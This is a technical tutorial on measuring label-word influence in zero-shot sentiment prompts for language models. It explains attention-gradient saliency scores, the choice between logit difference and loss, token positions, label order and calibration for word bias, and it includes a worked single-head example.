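# Measuring how much the label words in a zero-shot sentiment prompt drive a language model's answer

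## What is measured: label words, attention and the model's answer

Sentiment classification sorts texts by the opinion they express, most often into positive and negative. A large language model, a neural network that has learned to predict how a text continues, can do this without further training if the prompt describes the task. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the text to classify but no solved examples. Many such prompts also list the permitted answers, and the words that name those answers are the label words. The usual way to measure how much the label words contribute to the model's answer combines two quantities from inside the model, attention weights and gradients.

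One prompt can serve as the example throughout:

> Classify the sentence into one of the following sentiments: positive or negative. Sentence: The plot drags, but the acting is superb. Sentiment:

The prompt is close to one that *ZeroTuning* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used for SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. *ZeroTuning* studies how to improve models by adjusting their attention.

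### From the prompt to an answer

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "positive" is often a single token, while a rarer label may be split into several. Each token is given a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers (48 in GPT2-XL, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

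A layer has two parts. A feed-forward network works on each token's state separately. Attention moves information between tokens, and it is the only part that does. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. For a token at position $i$, a head computes a query vector from the state at $i$ and a key vector from the state at each position $j$ that it may draw on. The match between the two is $z_{ij}$, their dot product divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The head then turns these matches into attention weights:

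$$A(i,j)=\frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(z_{im})}$$

The weights are never negative and sum to one. The head uses them to mix a third set of vectors, the value vectors, into $\sum_{j\le i}A(i,j)\,v_j$, and the result goes into the state at $i$. A weight of 0.2 on "positive" multiplies that word's value vector by 0.2 in the sum, but the weight alone does not make the word important. For example, models typically place heavy attention on the first token of a prompt, which Han and colleagues describe as an attention sink, although this token carries little meaning.

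The two sums stop at $m=i$ and $j=i$ because each token in a decoder model, such as those in the GPT and Llama families, attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In the running prompt, the label words come before the sentence, so their states cannot contain any information about it. At every layer, their states are therefore the same whichever sentence is inserted. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of label words and attention, uses the same property in few-shot prompts to compute the states of label words once, store them and reuse them for new inputs. So if the label words help to separate a good review from a bad one, the difference must arise later in the prompt, in how strongly and through which heads the later tokens attend to them.

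The target position, written $q$, is the last token of the prompt, here the colon after "Sentiment". Attention from $q$ can reach the entire prompt. The model uses the final state at $q$ to compute a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax (the same exponential formula as above) converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The logit difference $\Delta$, which is the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative", is enough to compare these two answers. If only they are considered, the probability of "positive" is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, so a difference of 2 corresponds to about 88%.

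Researchers commonly compare only the permitted answers. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), a benchmark of zero-shot text classification, runs each prompt through the model once and applies the softmax to the listed options alone. This takes little compute, but it misses answers outside the list. Han and colleagues report that models sometimes respond "neutral" to SST-2 sentences even though the prompt offers only "positive" and "negative".

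A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one internal quantity changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If a head at the target position gives "positive" an attention weight of 0.10, and raising that weight to 0.11 would raise the logit difference by 0.03, the gradient is about 3. A single backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all attention weights, so the method is fast. However, a gradient describes only small changes, so an estimate based on it may be wrong when the attention link is removed completely. The saliency score, the main measure of label-word influence, is an attention weight multiplied by this kind of gradient.

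### Three kinds of prompt

Published work on sentiment prompts uses three designs, and results from one do not automatically hold for another.

| Prompt | Example | Position of the label words |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | Review: [text] Sentiment: Positive Review: [text] Sentiment: Negative Review: [new text] Sentiment: | After each solved example |
| Zero-shot, labels named | The running prompt | In the instruction |
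| Zero-shot, labels not named | Review: [text] Sentiment: | None |

The few-shot template comes from Wang and colleagues, whose main experiments gave the model one demonstration (a solved example) per class. Each label word there follows a review, so its state can take in information from that review before the target position draws on it. In the running prompt, the label words follow only an instruction, with no review before them. Their states can encode the wording of the task, and the state at "negative" can also encode that "positive" came before it. The same high score for label words would therefore mean something different in the two cases.

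Prompts that don't name the labels are just as common. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used "Review Text: TEXT, Review Sentiment:" and compared the logits of "Positive" and "Negative". *ZeroGen* (2022) illustrates zero-shot prompting with a review followed by "The sentiment of the movie review is". *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (2023) lists prompts of both kinds, such as "is the following movie good or bad?", which names the options, and "what is the sentiment?", which does not.

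An attention score for label words is undefined in such open prompts, because attention cannot reach a word that the prompt does not contain. This is easy to miss in the older literature, where "label word" can have a different meaning. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) uses the term for the answers whose probabilities the model compares, such as "good" and "bad", whether or not they occur in the prompt. An attention score should count only words in the prompt that name a possible answer. If a reviewer writes "a positive delight", that "positive" is part of the text to classify and should be left out of the score. Label words can also appear in the prompt without being the tokens that the model outputs, as when Aarab puts a letter in front of each option and compares the logits of the letters.

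There is some reason to expect named labels to affect a model's answer. *Gen-Z* (2023) argues that, in tasks that depend on the meaning of a text, a prompt can state the relevant concepts in plain language, which may make solved examples unnecessary. On that view, a phrase like "positive or negative" supplies part of the information those examples would give. But the argument is about how to specify a task, and it does not establish whether a given model uses the phrase.

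### Three meanings of "information flow"

Wang and colleagues say their saliency scores measure the significance of the information flow between words. Information flow in this sense is unrelated to Shannon information, which measures uncertainty in bits. The phrase is also vague enough to cover three separate questions, and a method that answers one can fail to answer the others.

**Dependence** is how strongly the output would change if the information a token passes on through attention changed. Saliency scores address this question. A label token can affect the target position directly or through tokens in between. Tigges and colleagues found such indirect effects in the model Pythia-2.8b, which was given short stories about characters who love or hate parties and had to continue them with a mood word. They replaced the information that attention draws from selected tokens with the corresponding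 information from a story with the opposite sentiment, and froze the attention weights so that the model could not shift its attention away from the altered tokens. Replacing it at the commas alone reduced the logit difference by 37%, and replacing it at the words before the commas reduced it by 38%. Those prompts named no labels, so the result is not direct evidence about label words, but it shows that a sizeable part of an influence can travel through punctuation. A score restricted to direct links to the target position would miss that part.

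**Encoding** concerns what one could read off a token's state. The commas in those stories have no sentiment of their own, yet their states carry the sentiment of the preceding phrase. Information can be present in a state without having much effect on the answer, as another comparison by Tigges and colleagues suggests. They looked for a "sentiment direction", a fixed combination of the numbers in a state that is high for positive text and low for negative text. In GPT2-small, a direction fitted to tell positive from negative words sorted tokens with 89% accuracy, and one fitted to change the model's output sorted them with 86% accuracy. They then used directions from the same two methods to swap sentiment between film-review phrases in Pythia-1.4b. The direction fitted to tell words apart reversed the model's answer in 17% of cases, and the one fitted to change the output reversed it in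 54%. Success at reading out sentiment was therefore a poor guide to control over the answer, although the two tests used different models and material, so the figures do not form a controlled comparison.

**Choice** is whether a token shifts the model's preference between the two answers. In an invented example, the logits are 8 for "positive", 6 for "negative" and 4 for "neutral", and blocking attention to the label words lowers the first two to 5 and 3. Among these three words, the probability of "positive" drops from 87% to 67%, so the output clearly depends on the label words. But the difference between the "positive" and "negative" logits stays at 2. In this example, the label words make the model more likely to answer with one of the listed options but don't affect which one.

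A similar division of labour appears in few-shot prompts. When Wang and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with only the stored states of their label words, the model tended to favour common tokens such as "the" over any label. Performance recovered considerably once they also kept the states of formatting words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". They suggest that the formatting helps the model determine what type of answer to give. In the running prompt, the label words could well do some of this too. A measurement that tracks the probability of the correct answer among all tokens would then include an influence of the label words that the logit difference does not show.

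### Why the measurement matters, and where it is possible

A correct answer is weak evidence that the model used the options it was offered. Tigges and colleagues had to discard only 17% of their test phrases to get a set that Pythia-1.4b, a small model by current standards, classified perfectly, even though their prompt never mentioned the words "positive" and "negative". The habit of following "Sentiment:" with one of those two words evidently comes from training. The model may also have memorized some test examples, since Aarab warns that public test sets can turn up in the undocumented parts of a model's training data. Someone who adds "mixed" to the list of options, or replaces "negative" with "critical", expects the model to use the list. If the model answers mostly from habit, these edits will have less effect than expected, and accuracy on the original two labels won't reveal the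 problem.

Gradients require the model's weights. Attention scores also require the full table of attention weights, which fast implementations such as FlashAttention do not expose, so an experimenter may have to switch to a slower one. With a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through its inputs and outputs, an experimenter can only change the prompt and observe the answer, for example by deleting the label words, renaming them or reversing their order. Han and colleagues made broadly similar changes to their SST-2 prompt, though on the open model Llama-3.1-8B and for a different purpose. Accuracy was 64.4% both with and without the opening task instruction, and 61.8% after they modified the instruction about the output format. Accuracy can stay the same even when many individual answers change, because new errors can offset new correct answers. Editing the prompt also does not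 show which tokens or layers carried an effect.

Restricting gradient work to open models is less of a limitation for sentiment than it would be for harder tasks. On the six sentiment datasets in Aarab's benchmark, Qwen3-8B reached an average macro F1 of 0.90, a measure of accuracy that weights each class equally and has a maximum of 1. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 0.46 under the same lettered format, roughly what guessing would achieve, so its saliency scores in that format would mostly describe how it guesses.

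## Preparing the prompt and choosing what to explain

To score the label words, the experimenter needs the positions of their tokens in the prompt and a single output number to take the gradient of. A mistake in either one produces a plausible-looking score for the wrong thing, without an error message.

### Finding the label tokens

In most vocabularies, "positive", "Positive" and " positive" with a leading space are three different tokens. Both labels in the running prompt are lower-case and follow a space, so the relevant tokens are the lower-case ones with a leading space. If the labels were in quotation marks, the space would come before the opening quotation mark, and the label tokens would usually not include it.

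The same question arises at the output. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1, which encodes "D" as token 35 and " D" as token 423, and tests how much this difference matters in multiple-choice questions. If a prompt ends in "Answer:", the natural next token is the letter with its space, but if the prompt already ends in a space, it is the bare letter. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, all 15 models scored higher in zero-shot prompts when the space was part of the answer token. Llama 3.1 8B went from 61.5% to 63.9%, and the change put a different model at the top of the ranking. On another dataset, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points. These were not sentiment tasks, but a prompt ending in "Sentiment:" has the same structure. The letters in the list of options had no leading space, so the better output token also differed from the one in the list. An experimenter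 should therefore look up the answer tokens at the output separately from the label tokens in the prompt.

Searching the prompt for a label word is unreliable because the review may also contain a word like "positive". A safer method is to record which characters each label occupies when assembling the prompt, then convert them to token positions using the character offsets that most tokenizers can return. This also finds every token of a label that the tokenizer splits. Split labels cause a separate problem at the output, because the model predicts only the first token of a label at the target position. If both labels start with the same token, as "unfavourable" and "unclear" might, the difference between their first-token logits is zero for every review.

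Prompts for chat models sit inside a template that marks the start and end of each turn, so the last token is no longer the colon after "Sentiment". Aarab used such a template for Qwen3-Reranker, a model that judges whether a text matches a description. The prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn and an empty reasoning block, after which the model should answer "yes" or "no". The target position is therefore the last token of the whole prompt. Measuring at the end of the user's text would explain a prediction that isn't used for the classification.

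Option letters and sentiment words should get separate scores. In Aarab's prompts for general language models, the text comes first, followed by options such as "A) The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive". Since "A)" comes before its description, the model's state at that letter cannot encode which sentiment it stands for. The model can connect the two only at the sentiment word or later, so a low score for the letters is little evidence about the words' influence. The instructions at the top of the same prompt also contain an "A" as an example option letter, which a simple search for the letter would wrongly count.

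### Loss or logit difference

The standard saliency score uses the gradient of the loss, $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability of label $y$ among all tokens in the vocabulary. This loss is the sum of two parts:

$$-\log p(y)=-\log P(\text{labels})-\log p(y\mid\text{labels})$$

$P(\text{labels})$ is the combined probability of "positive" and "negative". The first part is small when the model is likely to answer with one of the two labels, and the second is small when $y$ is much more likely than the other label. In the invented example above, blocking attention to the label words raises the loss on "positive" from 0.14 to 0.41, and the whole increase comes from the first part. A loss-based score can therefore be high for label words that have no effect on which label is more likely.

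The second part depends only on the logit difference $\Delta$. For the label "positive" it equals $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, and its gradient with respect to an attention weight $A$ is

$$-\,p(\text{negative}\mid\text{labels})\;\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial A}$$

For a single review, the factor in front is the same for every attention link, so a loss restricted to the two labels gives the same ranking of links as the logit difference. The factor matters when averaging over reviews. It is 0.12 at $\Delta=2$ and 0.0025 at $\Delta=6$, so reviews that the model classifies confidently contribute almost nothing to the average (an instance of gradient saturation).

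The loss also requires choosing between the true label and the label the model predicted, which differ only when the model is wrong. If a review is positive and $\Delta=-2$, the factor is 0.88 for the loss on the true label and 0.12 for the loss on the predicted one. An average based on true labels therefore gives this error about seven times as much weight as one based on predicted labels, and it can mainly describe the reviews that the model gets wrong.

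| Quantity | Question it answers | Needs correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the true label | What does success at the task depend on? | Yes |
| Loss on the predicted label | What does the answer the model gave depend on? | No |
| Logit difference | What does the preference between the two labels depend on? | No |

The logit difference suits the question of whether label words drive the choice. Before the experimenter takes absolute values, a positive gradient also shows that more attention to a token would favour "positive". The full loss on the predicted label is also worth computing, because a label word that scores high on the loss but low on the logit difference probably affects the form of the answer more than its content.

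All of these quantities assume that the answer is the next token. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Next Token*, point out that models often start their answer with a word such as "so", "a" or "very". Over more than 30 zero-shot prompts for SST-2, Llama 2 13B averaged 63.2% accuracy when they compared next-token probabilities. It averaged 80.1% when they added placeholder tokens to the end of the prompt and also used the predictions at those later positions. So next-token probabilities can understate how well the model can judge a review's sentiment. If $P(\text{labels})$ is tiny at the target position, the logit difference compares two continuations the model is unlikely to produce, and the experimenter should change the ending of the prompt before measuring anything.

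### Labels before or after the review

The running prompt puts the labels before the review, so the labels' states are the same for every review, and anything specific to a review has to arise in later tokens.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how much a similar restriction lowers accuracy in reading comprehension. They gave 21 decoder models a passage, a question and four answer options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the question and options first, about the same as with no passage. Flan-T5, whose encoder lets every prompt token attend to every other, lost only 2.3 points. Forgetting the options does not explain the drop, because models asked to repeat them did so at least as well when the options came before the passage. Unfamiliarity with the format explains little of it, since five solved examples raised accuracy by only 3.1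 points. Similarly, in *Mind the Gap*, putting the choices before the question lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on exam questions from 61.5% to 44.5%.

Ok and Lee also changed the models' internal states. Copying option states from a passage-first run into an options-first run raised accuracy by 6.0 points, while repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. In passage-first prompts, blocking attention from the options to the passage cut accuracy to 42.5%, well below the 54.5% for prompts where that attention was never possible. Some of the drop may therefore come from disrupting a computation that normally relies on that attention.

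The accuracy loss is probably smaller for sentiment. Reading-comprehension options are statements that the model must check against the passage, whereas the sentiment labels are always "positive" and "negative", and a model can pick up a review's tone without using them. The gap was also smaller for shorter passages, falling from over 20 points at about 200 tokens or more to around 7 at about 70, and SST-2 sentences are shorter still. The constraint on the label states holds exactly in any decoder model, regardless of its effect on accuracy.

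When the options come before the review, causal attention lets the review tokens attend to the labels. The model could therefore compare the two before the final step, although Ok and Lee conclude that it cannot. For example, while processing "superb", the model could use the state at "positive" and store the match in the state at "superb", where the target position could later read it. The attention weights from the review to the labels are worth saving too, to capture this indirect route.

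The labels can also come after the review, as in "Sentence: The plot drags, but the acting is superb. Is this positive or negative? Sentiment:". Each label token can then take in information from the review before the target position attends to it, much as label words do in few-shot prompts. A high score may then mean that the label token passes on information about the review, and the word itself may matter less. Ok and Lee found that attention to the options increased with depth when the options came first and decreased when they came last. Scores from the two placements measure different things, so a difference between them does not show that the words matter more in one prompt than in the other.

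The order of the labels complicates both placements. In "positive or negative", the second label can draw on the first but not the reverse, and it is also closer to the target position. In Ok and Lee's options-first prompts, accuracy fell by 22.4 points when the correct answer was the first option and by 9.9 when it was the last. A higher score for the second label may therefore be due to its position. Running "positive or negative" and "negative or positive" on the same reviews separates the effect of the word from the effect of position. Each word's score is its average over both orders, and the effect of position is the difference between scores in first and second place.

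### How much the wording of the labels matters

Replacing the label words with synonyms is a direct way to see whether they matter. Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025), in *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, did this on a large scale, though not for sentiment. Their main task was stance classification, which means deciding whether a text supports or opposes a claim. For nine English stance datasets, they collected label synonyms from the dictionary WordNet and the chatbot Claude, then removed unsuitable ones by hand, leaving between 31 and 248 label sets per dataset. The zero-shot prompt always listed the options before the texts, as the running prompt does, and only the labels changed. The main models were Flan-T5-xl and the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

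For every model and dataset, the best and worst label sets differed by more than 0.1 in macro F1. The widest gap was for Llama 3.1 on ibmcs, a two-class dataset of debate claims, where scores ranged from 0.300 to 0.898. The average was 0.805, so most wordings worked and a few failed badly. A model that always gave the same answer would score close to 0.300, and Li and colleagues saw this behaviour elsewhere. On a dataset of social media posts, for example, Flan-T5 answered "support" almost regardless of the text when the labels were "support", "deny" and "neither". Longer labels, such as "agree with the claim" instead of "agree", made little difference on average.

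They describe the average influence of label order as limited, which fits Flan-T5 better than Llama. Reordering the labels changed the score by 0.015 to 0.036 for Flan-T5, depending on the dataset, and by 0.044 to 0.158 for Llama 3.1. On one two-class dataset, swapping the two labels changed Llama 3.1's score by 0.126 on average. Reordering a good label set could also lower its score by more than 0.2 in extreme cases. These results support running both orders for the decoder models that dominate current use.

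Li and colleagues then looked for an internal sign of a good label set. They recorded the activations of the neurons in the last layer's feed-forward network as the model produced the first token of its answer, and computed their kurtosis:

$$\text{Kurtosis}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(N-\mu)^4]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[(N-\mu)^2]\right)^2}$$

where $N$ is a neuron's activation and $\mu$ the mean over all neurons. The value is high when a few neurons have extreme activations. Lower kurtosis tended to go with better classification, but the correlations were moderate (−0.36 for Llama 3.1 on ibmcs) and sometimes absent. Their method, LOADS, averages the kurtosis over 100 unlabelled texts for each candidate set and picks the set with the lowest value. It needs neither gradients nor correct answers. On the nine stance and two topic datasets, it beat the original labels in all 11 cases for Llama 3 and in 10 for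 Llama 3.1, where ibmcs rose from 0.678 to 0.886. Each of the two Flan-T5 models did worse on four of the 11 datasets. One of these was AG News, a news-topic dataset that was part of Flan-T5's training, which may have favoured the original labels.

LOADS is a way to choose labels, not a measure of their influence, because a low kurtosis doesn't show that the model draws on the label words more. Wang and colleagues had linked confusion between classes in few-shot prompts to similar key vectors at the classes' label words. Li and colleagues also tested this idea in zero-shot prompts on four two-class datasets, and found no significant relation between the similarity of the key vectors and performance.

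The spread in scores shows that the choice of label words matters. But changing "pro" to "endorse" alters both a word the model reads in the prompt and the word it has to produce as its answer, and either change could affect the score. Some of the failures may have come from a bias against outputting a particular word, which attention to the prompt would not explain.

### A preference for one label

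Models favour some words over others regardless of the review. If "positive" is simply a more likely continuation than "negative", a mildly negative review may still receive the answer "positive". *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* corrects this by multiplying each label's probability by a weight $\alpha$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. With two labels, this adds a constant to the logit difference:

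$$\Delta'=\Delta+\log\frac{\alpha_{\text{positive}}}{\alpha_{\text{negative}}}$$

Two methods set the weights without labelled data. Prior matching runs the prompt on a collection of unlabelled texts and chooses weights that make the average probability of each class equal its expected share, usually one half for two-class sentiment. The null-input method runs the prompt once with an empty text and sets each weight to one divided by the label's probability. This is equivalent to subtracting the empty text's logit difference from each review's. If the empty text's difference is 1.4 and a review has $\Delta=1.0$, the corrected value is −0.4, and the answer changes to "negative".

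The study tested both methods on Flan-T5-large with six prompts and 25 pairs of label words. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film-review excerpts, average accuracy before correction was 78.8%, with a standard deviation of 14.0 points across prompts and label pairs. The null-input method raised average accuracy to 89.1% and reduced the standard deviation to 3.8 points, while prior matching brought them to 90.9% and 1.6 points. Weights fitted with the correct answers reached only 91.2%. Evidently, most of the poor settings failed because the model favored one label word, even though it could still tell good reviews from bad ones.

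The correction was less effective on SST-2 for Llama 2 13B. Qian and colleagues used three stand-ins for an empty text. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 73.2% with "N/A", to 69.5% with an empty string and to 67.6% with a series of unknown-word tokens. None of them appreciably narrowed the spread across prompts. The result depends on which "neutral" input one picks, and prior matching on real reviews avoids that choice.

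The correction does not change the gradient of the logit difference used for the saliency score, because the added constant does not depend on the attention weights for the review. It can still change which label counts as predicted, and therefore which reviews fall into each group when an experimenter compares positive and negative answers. Loss gradients do change, because they include a factor that depends on the corrected probabilities.

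The logit difference from the empty-text run combines the model's default preference with any preference the instruction and the label words create. Running the open prompt "Review: [text] Sentiment:" with an empty text as well gives a rough idea of how much of the total preference is present when the prompt names no labels.

### A checklist for SST-2

1. Write the prompt so that it ends in "Sentiment:" with no space after the colon. For a chat model, apply the template first and take the last token of the result as the target position.
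2. Print the tokens of one complete prompt and check the label positions by eye. Leave out any "positive" or "negative" in the review.
3. Confirm that the two answer tokens differ, and record $P(\text{labels})$ for every review. If another token is usually the most likely one, revise the ending.
4. Prepare four versions of the prompt, with the labels before and after the review and in both orders.
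5. Run two different reviews through a labels-first version and compare the states at the label tokens. They should agree up to rounding error. If they don't, the positions are wrong or the model is not using causal attention.
6. Use the logit difference as the main quantity. Save the loss on the true and the predicted label too, along with each review's $\Delta$, so that it is possible to identify reviews with very small gradients later.
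7. Apply prior matching on unlabelled SST-2 sentences, and report accuracy before and after it.
8. Repeat the run with a second pair of labels, such as "good" and "bad", and report the scores for each pair separately.
9. Mark a few ordinary instruction words, such as "sentiments", as comparison tokens, and save their positions with those of the labels.

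## Computing the saliency score step by step

With the label positions and the output quantity chosen, one run through the model and one backward pass supply everything the score needs. In each layer $l$, Wang and colleagues multiply every attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, take the absolute value, and add up the results from all heads:

$$I_l(i,j)=\sum_h\left|A_{h,l}(i,j)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}(i,j)}\right|$$

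Here $A_{h,l}(i,j)$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to the token at position $j$ when it updates the state at position $i$. The result $I_l(i,j)$ is the saliency of the link from $j$ to $i$, so each layer has one number for every pair of tokens.

The calculation multiplies $A$ and $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial A$ element by element, so each entry of the result belongs to a single link. Wang and colleagues write the product as $A^{\top}\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial A$, which looks like matrix multiplication, but a matrix product would mix links that end at different positions. *Instance-adaptive Zero-shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2024) makes the element-by-element multiplication explicit in its version of the formula.

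### What the product estimates

Let $o_i=\sum_j A(i,j)\,v_j$ be a head's output at position $i$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $o_i$, which includes every effect that a change in $o_i$ has through later layers. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A(i,j)}=g_i\cdot v_j$$

The gradient is large when the value vector at $j$ points in a direction that strongly affects the loss. The score therefore corrects for attention sinks. The first token of a prompt may receive an attention weight of 0.6, but if its value vector barely affects the answer, the product of the weight and the gradient is close to zero.

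The reason for multiplying by the weight comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve by its tangent line. If a head's weight on a token falls from $A$ to zero, the tangent line predicts

$$\mathcal{L}(0)-\mathcal{L}(A)\approx -A\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial A}$$

For a single head, the saliency is the size of this predicted change. It estimates how much the loss would change if the head lost the link while all other weights stayed fixed. The remaining weights would then no longer sum to one.

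Gradient saliency became popular in image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, computed the gradient of one class's raw score with respect to each pixel, and used its absolute value as the pixel's importance. In a 2013 competition, the resulting maps located objects with a top-5 error of 46.4%, even though the network had learned only from class labels. The winning system, which was fully supervised, had an error of 29.9%. Because these maps use only the gradient, they measure how sensitive the score is to changes in a pixel, not how much the pixel's current value contributes to the score.

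The multiplication comes from research on removing parts of a network. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each attention head's output by a mask variable $\xi_h$, which is 1 when the head is active and 0 when it is removed. They defined a head's importance as the average size of the gradient with respect to this variable:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\xi_h}\right|=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

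$\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output, a vector, so the transpose here denotes a dot product. Placing a mask variable on a single attention weight instead of a whole head gives the saliency of a link. Adding the signed products for all links in a head gives $\sum_i o_i\cdot g_i$, the quantity inside the absolute value in Michel and colleagues' formula.

Their experiments give some evidence that such estimates identify parts a model can do without. They ranked the heads of an English–French translation model and of BERT, an earlier language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They could remove the lowest-ranked heads, up to about 20% of the translation model's and 40% of BERT's, without a noticeable effect, but performance dropped sharply when they removed more. The ranking also worked better than one based on the measured effect of removing each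 head separately.

*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) compared the Taylor method with its own score for individual attention links, combined into a ranking of heads. The two performed about equally well overall, but on a sentence-inference task with only 10% of the heads left, accuracy was about 60% with the link-based ranking and 40% with the Taylor method. The Taylor method relies on a tangent line, which is least reliable for large changes, so its weakness under heavy pruning is unsurprising. None of these experiments tests whether the saliency score ranks single links correctly in a sentiment prompt.

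*Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) formally states the limits of the head score. It bounds the loss increase from masking heads above by the first-order terms plus a quadratic term, which depends on how sharply the loss curves and on the size of the head outputs. It also points out that two heads can have similar importance scores but very different attention patterns. Head scores therefore cannot identify which tokens matter, so measuring the influence of label words requires scores for the links between tokens.

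### A worked example with one head

Suppose a model has a single attention head whose output at the target position determines the answer. The head gives a weight of 0.30 to "positive", 0.10 to "negative", 0.50 to the review and 0.10 to everything else. One unit of attention adds 4 to the logit difference if it goes to "positive", −4 if it goes to "negative", 3 if it goes to the review and 0 if it goes elsewhere. The logit difference is

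$$\Delta=0.30\cdot4+0.10\cdot(-4)+0.50\cdot3+0.10\cdot0=2.3$$

If we consider only the two labels, the probability of "positive" is $1/(1+e^{-2.3})=0.909$. The loss on "positive" is $\log(1+e^{-2.3})=0.096$, and its gradient with respect to a token's weight is −0.091 times that token's effect per unit of weight. The saliency of "positive" is its weight times the size of this gradient, or $0.30\times4\times0.091=0.109$.

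| Source of the link | Attention | Effect on $\Delta$ per unit | Contribution to $\Delta$ | Saliency | Actual change in loss if the link is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "positive" | 0.30 | +4 | +1.2 | 0.109 | +0.192 |
| "negative" | 0.10 | −4 | −0.4 | 0.036 | −0.031 |
| Review | 0.50 | +3 | +1.5 | 0.137 | +0.276 |
| Elsewhere | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label-to-target score $S_{pq}$ is the mean of the two label saliencies, $(0.109+0.036)/2=0.073$.

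The gradient alone would rank "positive" and "negative" equally, although the head draws three times as much from "positive". The attention weight alone would give the unused tokens the same importance as "negative". Multiplying the two avoids both errors and orders the links correctly here.

The estimated sizes are less accurate. Removing the link to "positive" raises the loss by 0.192, against an estimate of 0.109. Removing the link to the review raises it by 0.276, about twice the estimate of 0.137. The estimates are too low because they follow the tangent line, while the loss curves upwards as $\Delta$ falls. If the experimenter uses the logit difference instead of the loss, the estimates in this example are exact, because $\Delta$ is a weighted sum. In a real model, later layers and normalization steps make the logit difference nonlinear as well.

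The result also depends on how the link is removed. The figures in the table are calculated with the other weights held fixed, so removing "positive" lowers $\Delta$ from 2.3 to 1.1. If the link is blocked before the softmax instead, its weight of 0.30 is redistributed among the remaining tokens. The review's weight then rises to 0.71, and $\Delta$ falls only to 1.57. A later test that blocks links this way should not be expected to reproduce the saliency scores exactly.

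Saliency scores use absolute values, so they do not show that the label words affect the logit difference in opposite directions. Together, the label words contribute $1.2-0.4=0.8$ to the logit difference, about 35% of the total. Their final-row share, which is their share of all saliency arriving at the target position, is $0.146/0.282$, or 52%. This share is higher because it adds the effect of "negative" instead of subtracting it. That is sensible for measuring how much the answer depends on the label words, but 52% is not the part of the model's preference that comes from them.

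The number of tokens also matters. If the review has ten tokens with equal weights of 0.05 and equal effects, each has a saliency of 0.014. The average label link is then more than five times as salient as the average review link, although the review's total saliency is nearly the same as that of the two labels combined. It therefore helps to report both the mean per link and the total per group.

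### Sorting the links into groups

Wang and colleagues summarize a layer by dividing its links into three groups and averaging the saliency within each group. The label words are at positions $p_1,\ldots,p_C$, one per class.

$$S_{wp}=\operatorname{mean}\{I_l(p_k,j): j<p_k\}$$

$$S_{pq}=\operatorname{mean}\{I_l(q,p_k)\}$$

$$S_{ww}=\operatorname{mean}\{I_l(i,j): j<i,\ \text{all remaining links}\}$$

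$S_{wp}$ measures the information flow from earlier tokens to the label words, $S_{pq}$ measures the flow from the label words to the target position, and $S_{ww}$ is the average flow between all other token pairs. All three exclude a token's attention to itself.

The order of the indices can cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues define $I_l(i,j)$ as the flow from $j$ to $i$, but they print the pairs for $S_{pq}$ as $(p_k,q)$. Under their definition, these pairs are flows from the target back to the label words, which causal attention does not allow, so the score would be zero in every layer. The pairs should be $(q,p_k)$, as above. Yuan and colleagues put the source first and the destination second, so code written for one convention fails with the other.

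The formula also assumes that each label is one token. If a label splits into two tokens that share its attention, averaging over tokens can halve its score even though the label's total influence hasn't changed. Summing the saliency of each label's tokens before averaging over labels prevents this.

### What changes in a zero-shot prompt

In a few-shot prompt, a high $S_{wp}$ may mean that information about the solved examples is flowing into their label words. In the running prompt, only the instruction comes before the label words, so $S_{wp}$ measures how much the answer depends on the information that flows into them from the instruction.

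This $S_{wp}$ can still vary between reviews, even though the attention weights and value vectors on these links are identical for every review, because the gradients depend on what happens later in the prompt. The answer may depend heavily on the state at "negative" for one review and hardly at all for another.

A zero-shot analysis needs a different set of groups, since $S_{ww}$ would otherwise put the review's links together with all the rest.

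| Group | What it measures in the running prompt |
|---|---|
| Instruction to labels | How much the answer depends on the context the label words took in |
| Labels to target ($S_{pq}$) | The direct influence of the label words |
| Labels to review | Influence that may travel through the review's tokens |
| Review to target | The direct influence of the text to classify |
| All remaining links | Background level |

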